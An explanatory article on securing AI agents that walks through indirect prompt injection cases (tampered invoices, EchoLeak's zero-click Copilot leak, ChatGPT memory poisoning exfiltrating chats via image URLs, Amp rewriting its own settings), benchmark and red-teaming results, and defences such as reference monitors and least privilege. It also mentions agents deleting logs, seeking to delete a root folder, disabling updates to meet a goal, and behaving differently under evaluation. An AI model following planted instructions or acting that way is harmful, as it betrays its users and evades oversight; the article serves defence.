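# Securing AI agents: secure development, robustness training and explainability-based monitoring

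## What an AI agent is and how attackers redirect it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model itself only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that output into actions, such as sending an email, running a command or moving money, and passes the results back so that the model can choose the next action. Agents work as office assistants, programming tools and web browsers that fill in forms for their users. They act with their users' permissions, and much of the text they handle comes from strangers, who can use it to try to redirect them. Developers defend against this by building the system so that a redirected agent can do little harm, training the model to resist, and monitoring the model's internal activity for signs of an attack.

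### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to pay an invoice that a supplier sent this morning. The work runs as follows.

1. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the model's input. It joins the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any notes that the agent saved in *memory* during earlier sessions, and the user's request.
2. The model processes this input and outputs a *tool call*, a short structured text with the name of a tool and its settings. Here the call is a search of the inbox.
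3. The harness runs the search and appends the result, the supplier's email with its invoice, to the input.
4. The model processes the longer input and outputs the next call: a payment, with the amount and the account number copied from the invoice.
5. The harness carries out the payment and appends the bank's confirmation. The loop continues until the model outputs a message to the user in place of a tool call.

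The model only proposes a payment and the harness makes it, so a check can be added between the two steps. In their guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list much the same parts (model, tools, external data, memory, planning) and warn that each one increases the attack surface. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task, which adds more loops of the same kind.

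### Instructions and data in one stream

Now suppose someone has tampered with the invoice, adding an instruction for the assistant to pay a different account. After step 3, that instruction is in the same input as the user's request.

A language model's input is a single sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes each new token from everything before it. Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins, and they can put delimiters around a tool's output. But these markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model tend to respond to them in a certain way. Text inside the delimiters can therefore still steer the output as a command would. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the lack of a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

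Older software had the same problem. When a website pasted a visitor's text straight into a database query, the visitor could rewrite the query. Developers solved this with prepared statements, which send the query and the text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, cites prepared statements as a precedent but acknowledges that language models have no equivalent, because they process trusted and untrusted text together. Checking the form of the input, another classic remedy, does not work well for language models either, because free-form language has no fixed schema to check it against, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*.

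Making the agent ignore every instruction it finds in data would not help, because the user wants it to act on some of them. A genuine invoice, for example, contains instructions to pay a certain sum, by a certain date, to a certain account. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, therefore class text in a tool's output as an injection when it instructs the agent to do something other than what the user asked. A note reminding people to bring a laptop to a meeting is then harmless, although it reads like an order. The rule is sensible, but it does not cover a forged invoice with a false account number. Such an invoice contains no instruction to the agent and might fool a human clerk too, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent the fraud.

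### Injections, jailbreaks and other ways in

The usual name for the attack on the invoice is *indirect prompt injection*. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user's request. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the agent. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake and colleagues, introduced it as an attack on applications built around language models. Some agencies call it agent hijacking.

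*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *jailbreak* from a prompt injection by whose intentions the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, typically to get dangerous information. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user, whose data or money is at stake. The difference matters for defence because many jailbreaks request something plainly harmful, which a model can refuse, whereas a prompt injection can request something the email assistant is meant to do, such as paying an account.

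Attackers can also redirect agents toward subtler goals than theft. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants attacked agents in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker uses planted text to instruct an agent that is sorting emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking emails as read is a routine action, but here the user misses the deadline as a result.

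Documents and emails are the most obvious ways to redirect an agent, but attackers can also use its tools. The harness puts tool descriptions into the model's input, so whoever writes a description writes part of that input. According to the Australian guidance, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Attackers can exploit third-party packages by publishing a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one, or by waiting for an agent's tools to load new code while they run. The guidance gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in its workflow gains all of that access and can approve payments under the agent's trusted identity without triggering an alert.

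An attack that reaches an agent's memory can continue across sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for Mac. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Closing the document did not stop this, because the harness supplied the planted instructions again at the start of each session.

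### The Microsoft 365 Copilot leak of 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs, and it can read any email or file its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider make Copilot leak that material by sending a single email. The recipient did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, it retrieved the attacker's email alongside internal documents, followed the instructions in the email, and sent confidential details out through a web request.

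Reddy and Gujral report that the attack got past Copilot's classifier for injected prompts, its filter on outgoing links and its list of approved web domains. Microsoft was also slow to repair the flaw. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, the company attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim withheld its research until Microsoft had finished, then published it on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. In the flaw's public entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, Microsoft classified it as "injection", a broad class that also includes older attacks on databases.

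Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the attack works on a widely used product with several safeguards, but it doesn't show how often criminals try it. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the basic flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and he expected it to turn up elsewhere. It was also found that summer in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which a crafted email could direct to search a Gmail inbox and send out what it found. The request left from the provider's own servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network could miss it.

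### Where the three defences act

Between the tampered invoice and the lost money there are several steps, and the defences act on different ones.

Limits on permissions and data paths control what the harness will carry out. A *reference monitor*, code outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy before it runs, might allow payments only to accounts on an approved list of suppliers. A designer can also arrange the flow of data so that the invoice's text never reaches the component that picks the payee. These rules apply whatever the model outputs, but they can miss cases their author overlooked. For example, a payment of ten times the right sum to an approved supplier goes through unless the policy also limits amounts. The simplest restriction would be to remove the payment tool, but the user's task needs it.

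*Adversarial training* changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The developer trains the model on examples of attacks before release, so that at step 4 it is more likely to output the payment the user wanted. Because training cannot guarantee that output, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component however well it has been trained, and treats robustness as a useful way to reduce the load on the other defences.

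Monitoring happens while the agent runs. As the model processes the invoice, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A small classifier, called a *probe*, uses them to score how likely it is that the invoice contains an injection. If the score is high, the harness can hold the payment and ask the user, or run a slower check that uses more compute. The probe doesn't change the model. Its value depends on how many attacks it catches and how often it delays legitimate invoices.

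### AgentDojo, a common test

To compare defences, researchers need agents, tasks and attacks that others can rerun. Many use AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich with the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four applications, fills them with made-up data and gives the agent tools to use them.

| Application | Tools | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
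| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each security test pairs one user task with one attacker task from the same application. In one banking task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker tasks is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. This pair closely resembles the invoice example. The attack text goes in marked places in the benchmark's data, such as the body of an email or a file. Researchers can add tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) already counts over 900 pairs.

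After each run, ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated application: whether the money moved, and to whom. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a second language model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. The benchmark yields three scores:

- *benign utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks;
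- *utility under attack*, or task completion under attack, the share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects;
- *targeted attack success rate*, the share of security tests in which the attacker's goal is reached.

The attack success rate means little without the other two scores. An assistant that refuses to open any invoice has an attack success rate of zero. A weak model can also score well without resisting the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because the weaker ones followed the injection but failed to complete the attacker's task.

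An attack success rate also needs a stated denominator. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and 100% of the models were successfully attacked at least once. The competition's rules also affected these rates. To count as a success, an attack normally had to stay hidden from the user in the agent's final message, which lowered the rates. Participants could also see the agent's preceding conversation, which few real attackers can do, and this raised them.

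### Attackers who adapt

A *static attack* is one the tester fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test. An *adaptive attack* is one that someone designs, or uses a computer to search for, with that defence in mind. Real attackers can adapt their attacks in this way, and the same defence can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

Nasr and colleagues used the AgentDojo benchmark to test two defences that work by arranging the prompt. Spotlighting sets untrusted text apart with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against the benchmark's static attacks, the success rate was as low as 1%. The researchers then ran an automated search, in which a language model proposes variations of an attack and the program keeps the ones that do best. Success rose above 95% for both defences. Across 12 defences against injections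 or jailbreaks, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most, though the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The test was deliberately severe, with ample computing power for the attacker, and the researchers warn against using its numbers to rank the defences. That severity seems right for testing whether a defence holds at all.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the same pattern with human attackers, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). Its testers worked with the UK AI Security Institute on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. They developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, then tried them on other workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in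 AgentDojo's other three applications, so an attacker may not need to know the target in detail. An attacker may not need to know the exact model either. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reports that attacks that beat the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

### Repeated attempts

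AgentDojo tries each attack once. Someone who sends emails can send hundreds, at almost no cost. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 95% after three hundred. In the competition, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, an attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded at least once after 139 attempts at the lower rate and after 8 at the higher.

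The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but CAISI's data don't fit that assumption. Its testers repeated each of five attacker tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. For a 57% success rate and 25 attempts, the formula gives practically 100%. One likely reason for the gap is that the average hides lasting differences between tasks. For example, a filter that blocks a given text will block the same text on every attempt. If one task in five never succeeded and the other four succeeded 71% of the time (invented figures, for illustration), the average would start at 57% and never rise above 80%, however many times the testers repeated the tasks.

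An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because *p* then rises from one attempt to the next. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so neither effect dominated. Those totals pool many people and scenarios, so they support a steady average rate but are weak evidence about a hundred attempts on one mailbox. For that case the formula is a rough guide, best suited to an attacker who varies the text or writes to many different users. The formula also shows how much a partial defence helps. Cutting *p* from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for the same 63% chance from a hundred to a thousand. A patient attacker can still succeed, but a thousand attempts are much easier to notice.

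## Building security in from the threat model to release

A developer has to decide which defences an agent needs before it does real work. Secure development means making those decisions in a set order, from the first design to the attack response plan, so that each step produces what the next one needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies describe such a process for agents in *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced on 1 May 2026. The agencies regard an agent as an IT system that belongs in an organisation's existing security programme, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

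### Assets and untrusted inputs

The work starts from a description of the planned agent and produces two lists.

The first is a list of assets, the things the organisation could lose. For the assistant that pays invoices, these include the money in the account, the contents of the mailbox, the key the harness uses to log in to the bank, and the logs an investigator would need after a theft. The second list covers all the text an outsider can write or change, such as emails, attachments, and the descriptions and outputs of other companies' tools. Saved memory belongs there too, because the agent may have copied a note from an email weeks earlier.

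The six agencies describe a case in which developers shouldn't trust the user's own request, though they usually do. A company gives an agent broad write access to its file systems so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether this employee may order that.

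### A threat model for the invoice agent

Threat modelling uses the two lists to produce a set of possible attacks, each with a planned control and a test. The designer traces the route from every untrusted input to every action that touches an asset. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the general guidelines of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, similarly advises system owners to map an agent's workflow and look for points an attacker could exploit.

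For the invoice agent, part of the result might look like this:

| Way in | Possible harm | Planned control | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in an invoice | Payment to the attacker | Harness takes the account number from the supplier records | Plant instructions in test invoices and inspect the simulated bank |
| Forged invoice with a false account number | Payment to the attacker | Same control, plus a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes its record | Submit forged invoices that contain no instructions |
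| False bank details saved in memory | Wrong payment in a later session | Harness never takes payment details from memory | Plant the details in one session and request payment in the next |
| Changed description of an outside tool | Mailbox contents sent to a stranger | Harness refuses any description that differs from the approved one | Change the description and try to start the agent |
| Genuine invoice sent twice | Double payment | Harness refuses an invoice number it has already paid | Submit the same invoice again |

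It helps to start from the assets, as the second row shows. A designer who asks how money could reach the wrong account will find both prompt injection and the forged invoice, and one control covers most of the risk from each. Someone who started from prompt injection would probably miss the forged invoice, because it contains no instruction to the agent.

The last row need not involve an attacker. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which the analyst asks when each action a system can perform would be unsafe. For example, a payment is unsafe if the agent sends it to the wrong account, makes it twice or makes it too late.

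The team then ranks the entries. The agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, which puts payments near the top because a company may never get the money back. They also sort the risks of agents into five categories, which a team can use to check its list for gaps:

- *Privilege.* The agent has more access than its task requires, or an attacker steals its credentials. One example is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.
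- *Design and configuration.* In the agencies' scenario, a customer support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later compromises its scheduling component can reuse those approvals, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- *Behaviour.* The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
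- *Structure.* An error or a hijack spreads through connected agents because each accepts the previous one's output as true.
- *Accountability.* Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the logs don't show which of them caused it.

The agencies point to published lists of attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its rankings of software risks. They warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models focus on the model and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP now has a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which the agencies include in their further reading.

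### Third-party models and tools

Few teams build every part of an agent themselves, so the next step is to approve a version of each part that comes from elsewhere (the model, tools, software packages and other companies' agents). The six agencies recommend checking that each part comes from a trusted source, keeping a registry of approved parts, and restricting the agent to tools and versions that the organisation regularly re-verifies.

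The team records the result in a *software bill of materials*, an inventory of a product's components with their versions and suppliers. If a researcher reports malicious code in one version of a program that reads PDF invoices, a company with up-to-date bills can search them to find every agent that uses that version. Without them, someone has to inspect the agents one at a time.

This method is less reliable for agents. A tool that loads new packages while it runs may use code that isn't in the inventory. An outside company can change a tool it hosts without changing the tool's name. A team also can't tell from a model's name and version whether someone tampered with its training data. The team can at least save the exact text of each approved tool description and have the harness check the current description against it before every session.

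Agent developers may also have little control over risks in outside components. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 agent developers at IBM, and 15 described having limited control over risks in components that other teams had built or that they considered someone else's job. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool did not prioritize it, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround. A bill of materials would have listed the tool correctly but would not have fixed the vulnerability.

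### Testing the whole agent

In the testing step, the team tests a working version of the agent against the threat model and records which attacks succeed. The team has to test the assembled agent because the harness, tools, memory and permissions all affect what an attack can achieve. A model that resists an injection in a chat window may follow the same text when a trusted tool returns it.

The six agencies recommend running these tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where a hijacked agent can do no real damage. Testers should draw their scenarios from the threat model, then vary the tools, the degree of autonomy and the presence of other agents. They should also sample several responses to the same input, since an agent that behaves well once may misbehave the next time. The agencies also advise red teaming, which developers increasingly automate.

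During testing, one of the IBM developers discovered that an attacker could break into an agent and take complete control of the system it ran on. The company's cybersecurity team also flagged the agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the files on a computer.

### Release criteria

The team should write release criteria before testing, so that nobody is tempted to adjust them to fit the results. The six agencies set no numerical threshold, so each organisation has to choose its own. One IBM developer required an agent to succeed at least 80% of the time, on the grounds that below this level it was harming the system it was supposed to help. This criterion covers reliability, but security needs separate ones, because an agent can complete nearly all its tasks and still obey a planted instruction.

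A run of tests in which no attack succeeds is weaker evidence than it looks. As with an attacker's repeated attempts, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

AgentDojo, the benchmark described above, has 144 security tests for banking. An agent that passed all of them could still have an attack success rate as high as about 2%. At that rate, someone who sent a hundred malicious emails would have roughly a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, the agent would have to pass about 3,000 tests without a failure.

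Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the tests are a fair sample of what attackers will do, and newly written attacks can succeed far more often than those in a benchmark. A criterion for the model's behaviour should therefore specify how much effort the testers put in, for example two weeks of attacks by people who know the design. The criteria for the harness can be stricter. If the harness pays an account missing from the supplier records, a programmer can find and fix the faulty line, so the team can require zero known failures. The team should rerun both sets of tests whenever it changes the model or a tool.

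Release can also happen in stages, and the agencies recommend starting with limited access and expanding it as operators gain experience. An invoice agent might first draft payments for a person to approve, then make small payments to known suppliers by itself. If the company follows the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, though, it should probably stop at drafts. The agencies also recommend requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. This would be unnecessary if everyone kept agents to low-risk tasks, so the agencies presumably expect some organisations to go further. They also encourage organisations to ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. Ordinary accounting software might be enough for invoices in a standard format.

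### Incidents and rollback

The last step before release is to write a plan based on the threat model and the list of approved versions, and to have staff practise it. The plan should name who can stop the agent, who can cancel its credentials and who will contact the bank. The six agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, because a person may notice too late.

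Rollback means returning to an earlier version known to work. For most software, that involves restoring old code and perhaps old data, but for an agent, the team also has to restore the model version, standing instructions, tool descriptions and memory. Section 1 described an attack that planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. Reinstalling the app would not remove such instructions if the memory survived, so the team needs a copy of the memory from before the attack.

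A rollback cannot recover a payment. Some IBM developers designed their agents so that every action could be undone, but others said this was impossible for some of their agents. For actions that cannot be undone, the plan has to rely on delays and spending limits set in advance. Investigators will also need accurate logs, so the agencies recommend denying agents write access to the logs and requiring a person to review any deletion request before it is carried out.

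A company that uses someone else's agent also has to plan for the vendor taking a long time to fix a flaw. Microsoft took months to fix EchoLeak, and a customer who had known about it would have needed a way to switch off Copilot's access to sensitive files in the meantime.

### Which documents bind anyone

None of the official documents on agent security described here creates a legal duty by itself. The six agencies make recommendations. CSA published Singapore's addendum on 17 June 2026, after a public consultation from October to December 2025. It presents the addendum as support for system owners, with practical controls for each stage of development. The worked examples include coding assistants, automated client onboarding and fraud detection. The last two normally involve personal or financial data, so CSA seems to accept uses that the six agencies advise against. Singapore's Infocomm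 Media Development Authority issued a separate governance framework for agents in January 2026, which Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* describes as non-binding too.

In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). The plan includes sets of controls for five kinds of use, among them single agents, multi-agent systems, and secure software development by AI developers. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST started a programme specifically for agents in February 2026. CAISI, which is part of NIST, leads the programme and has also asked the public for information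 on securing agents.

Voluntary standards can become binding through contracts. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that NIST's programme may eventually influence procurement requirements, vendor checks and what supervisors expect in regulated industries. Existing law already affects some developers' choices. Of the 35 people Lee and colleagues interviewed, 11 ranked risks partly by the consequences of breaking the rules, and the researchers identify the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act as important influences.

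### What developers at IBM did

The interviews by Lee and colleagues give a rare view of how developers handle these risks in practice. The participants came from different product teams, and all had worked on the risks of an agent with human users. Each completed a questionnaire and then an interview of about an hour. They ranked five risks to their product and drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk that their team had tried to reduce. The diagram puts the risk in the middle, its causes and the controls that prevent them on one side, and its consequences and the controls that limit them on the other. The researchers then sorted the controls into five strategies and counted how many participants mentioned each type.

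| Strategy | Controls, with number of participants out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Constrain what makes the product an agent | Fixed steps or response formats (15); fewer or narrower tools and reversible actions (8); human approval (7); easier goals (5) |
| Reduce errors and recover from them | Checks on actions and outputs (14); retries and self-correction (5); time limits (3) |
| Secure data and tools | Filtering of inputs and outputs (11); access control (9) |
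| Prevent misunderstandings with users | Visible traces, sources and explanations (13); help with writing requests (6) |
| Apply established engineering practice | Code review, testing, monitoring and backups (14); better choice of models and data (9) |

Many of these controls made the product less autonomous. One developer replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. Another said that the tools became less valuable the more the team restricted them. Lee and colleagues see a tension between adding autonomy to make a product useful and removing it to make the product safe. Much of this is least privilege, and a security engineer might not mind losing autonomy that the task never needed. But 12 participants said that mitigation could reduce an agent's performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering work it required.

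The participants also doubted some of their own controls. Seventeen worried about inconsistency, often because the control was a language model, such as a second agent that checks the first. Ten had trouble assessing risks. A developer of a legal compliance agent said there was almost no way to determine whether an answer was correct.

The counts show what participants mentioned in conversation, so they are not adoption rates. Many of the controls target ordinary mistakes, and a check that catches a badly planned task may do nothing against an attacker. The participants all worked at one company and had experience of dealing with risk, so developers elsewhere may well do less.

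### How strong the evidence is

The best measurements in this area concern testing. Experiments by CAISI and by Nasr and colleagues show that testers who develop new attacks find weaknesses that ready-made tests miss. It's reasonable to infer that such testing makes agents safer if developers fix those weaknesses, but the experiments did not measure how often attackers compromised deployed agents.

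The rest of the process has weaker support. The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is expert judgement. The six agencies illustrate the risks they describe with invented scenarios and give no compromise rates. Threat modelling, bills of materials and incident plans come from ordinary software security. Lee and colleagues studied what developers do and why, but did not measure whether those practices reduced attacks.

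A direct test of these practices would compare compromise rates in agents built with and without them, but this would be hard to do well. Companies that follow the whole process probably also choose safer tasks and employ better security staff, which would make the process look more effective than it is. Careful companies might also report more compromises, because they keep the logs needed to notice them.

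There is still a good case for carrying the practices over to agents. An agent runs on ordinary computers and networks, and attackers can steal its credentials or tamper with its software packages as they would with any other program. The six agencies make this argument, and it seems right for the parts of an agent that are ordinary code. A permission check or a list of approved versions works the same way whatever the model outputs. These steps also cost little compared with a stolen payment.

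The case against carrying them over is that a model is harder to fix and test than ordinary code. When programmers fix a flaw in a database query, they can rerun the failed test and expect the same result every time. An agent may respond differently to the same request, and no single line of code contains its tendency to follow planted instructions. The agencies add that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, that problems often arise from interactions between parts that work well separately, and that small changes in wording can change the results of current evaluations. They conclude that gaps in these methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

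These objections weaken the test results more than the process. A team can still list its assets, pin its versions and practise its response, but it should treat a good score for the model as an estimate that may not hold against the next attacker. It also matters where the team puts each control. Many of the IBM developers wrote their agents' rules into the prompt, and one observed that since the agent can violate such rules, the constraints "are not really constraints". A rule against paying unknown accounts is more dependable in the harness, where programmers can test it like any other code.

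## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

A rule in the harness protects the company's money only if the agent can't rewrite or bypass it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore separates the parts of an agent that enforce security from the parts that shouldn't need to be trusted. The model and nearly everything it reads, including tool outputs, are untrusted. The enforcing parts make up the *trusted computing base*, which has to work correctly for the security rules to hold. It includes the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy and the reference monitor that applies the policy.

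In this design, the monitor blocks a harmful payment whether the tool call results from an injected instruction, a misread invoice or a flaw in training. But the trusted code has to be secure against the model, much as an operating system has to be secure against a hostile program. Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph, failed to meet this requirement because it could edit its own settings file. An attacker could use an injection to add commands to the list that Amp ran without asking.

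The trusted part should also be small, because a short program is easier to check. But using a second language model to approve or refuse actions puts a model back into the trusted part and gives the attacker another model to fool.

### One payment through the reference monitor

Suppose the model has read an invoice and outputs a call to pay a supplier 800 euros. With a reference monitor in place, the payment proceeds as follows.

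1. *Request.* The harness does not run the call. It passes the monitor the name of the tool, the payee, the account, the amount and the invoice number, together with the identity of the user.
2. *Policy lookup.* The monitor finds the rules for payments. It gets the facts they depend on from places the agent cannot write to, here the supplier records and the list of paid invoices.
3. *Decision.* The monitor compares the call with the rules and returns one of three answers: allow, refuse or ask a person.
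4. *Execution.* If the answer is "allow", trusted code adds the bank key and sends exactly the payment that the monitor checked. If it is "refuse", the harness returns an error to the model, which may propose something else.
5. *Log.* The monitor records the request, the rule and the outcome in a file the agent cannot alter.

These controls work only if every action passes through the monitor, a requirement called *complete mediation*. If the agent can also open a browser and log in to the bank, it can move money without going through the payment rules.

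A policy for the invoice agent could be quite short:

- The agent may read the accounts mailbox and the supplier records but may not change either.
- It may pay only suppliers in the records, at the account number held there, and may pay each invoice number only once.
- Payments above 1,000 euros need approval from a named member of the finance team, and payments may not exceed 5,000 euros a day in total.
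- It may send email only to the finance team.
- It may connect only to the company's mail server and the bank.
- The monitor refuses everything else.

The last rule makes the policy *default-deny*, so an action that nobody thought of fails instead of going through. The policy gives these results:

| Action the model proposes | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay a listed supplier 800 euros at its recorded account | Allowed |
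| Pay the account number in a tampered invoice | Refused, because the number differs from the records |
| Change the supplier's recorded account, then pay | Refused, because the records are read-only |
| Forward the mailbox to a stranger | Refused, because the recipient is outside the finance team |
| Pay a listed supplier 4,200 euros | Held until a person approves |
| Pay a listed supplier 800 euros for goods that never arrived | Allowed |

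The last payment is a loss that the policy permits. A rule that matched each invoice to a delivery record would stop it.

### Least privilege in practice

The invoice policy applies *least privilege*, meaning the agent gets only the permissions its task needs. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, NVIDIA reports that its red team spent six months attacking AI agents, many of them connected to chat systems, and typically found the same four weaknesses in the ones it could exploit. This vendor assessment gives no counts and includes an NVIDIA product among its recommended sandboxes, but the weaknesses are concrete and each has a matching control.

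Many of the agents had no access control. Each held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network, so a colleague could use that employee's access by asking the agent. NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and giving it no more access than the person making the request has.

Some agents have tools that can run arbitrary code. A list of approved commands offers limited protection, because everyday programming commands, such as those that test a project or install a package, run whatever code the project or package contains. Removing the command-line tool may not be enough either, because if an agent can write to a settings file, another program may later run what it wrote. A *sandbox* limits the damage by having the operating system block the agent from reading or writing files outside its own workspace.

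The third weakness was unrestricted outgoing network connections, which let an attacker take data out or control the machine directly. Where an agent could reach only a short list of addresses, the testers had to do everything through its chat window, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. Network limits alone wouldn't protect the invoice agent, because it has to reach the mail server and an attacker could use email to send data out. The policy therefore also needs its rule on recipients.

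Finally, the testers found passwords and access tokens in plain text in settings files, command histories and the agents' working environments. Even when the network limits worked, they could often get an agent to reveal these secrets in the chat. Keeping secrets out of the model's reach prevents this, as in step 4 above, where trusted code adds the bank key after the check. *Per-task credentials* limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. For example, a token might permit one payment of 800 euros to one supplier and expire after five minutes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is done.

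### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these ideas to eleven attacks published by security researchers and names the principles each one violated. Most violated more than one.

| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow (sensitive data must not reach untrusted places) | 11 | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent secret keys to an outsider inside a network look-up |
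| Least privilege | 6 | Devin, another coding agent, put its whole file system online with a tool meant for testing |
| Complete mediation | 3 | An encoded script got past DeepSeek's input filter and stole a user's login token |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted base | 2 | Amp changed its own settings |
| Allowance for human weakness | 2 | A web page talked an agent into pasting a hidden command into a terminal |

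Several failures combined in the attack on the memory of the ChatGPT app for Mac, described in section 1. The model followed the planted instructions and added an invisible image to its replies in later conversations. The image's web address pointed to the attacker's server and contained text from the conversation. When the app tried to load the image, it sent that text to the attacker.

The paper finds three violations here. Text from a stranger could change the app's memory, which the app treated as trusted. The app could contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't require it. Nothing stopped it from sending private conversations to an unknown address. Asking the user before saving anything from a document could have stopped the attack at the start, and loading images only from approved servers could have stopped it at the end. Neither fix is certain to work. EchoLeak,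 for instance, got past Copilot's list of approved domains.

Nobody rebuilt the eleven products with better controls and ran the attacks again, so the paper's counts show which principles the attacks violated, not how many attacks those principles would have prevented. The cases aren't a random sample, since ten of them come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose blog appears among the paper's affiliations. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For the memory case, the paper's text lists least privilege but its table omits it. Knowing that all eleven attacks violated a principle also doesn't help a developer much in deciding what to build first.

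### The Rule of Two

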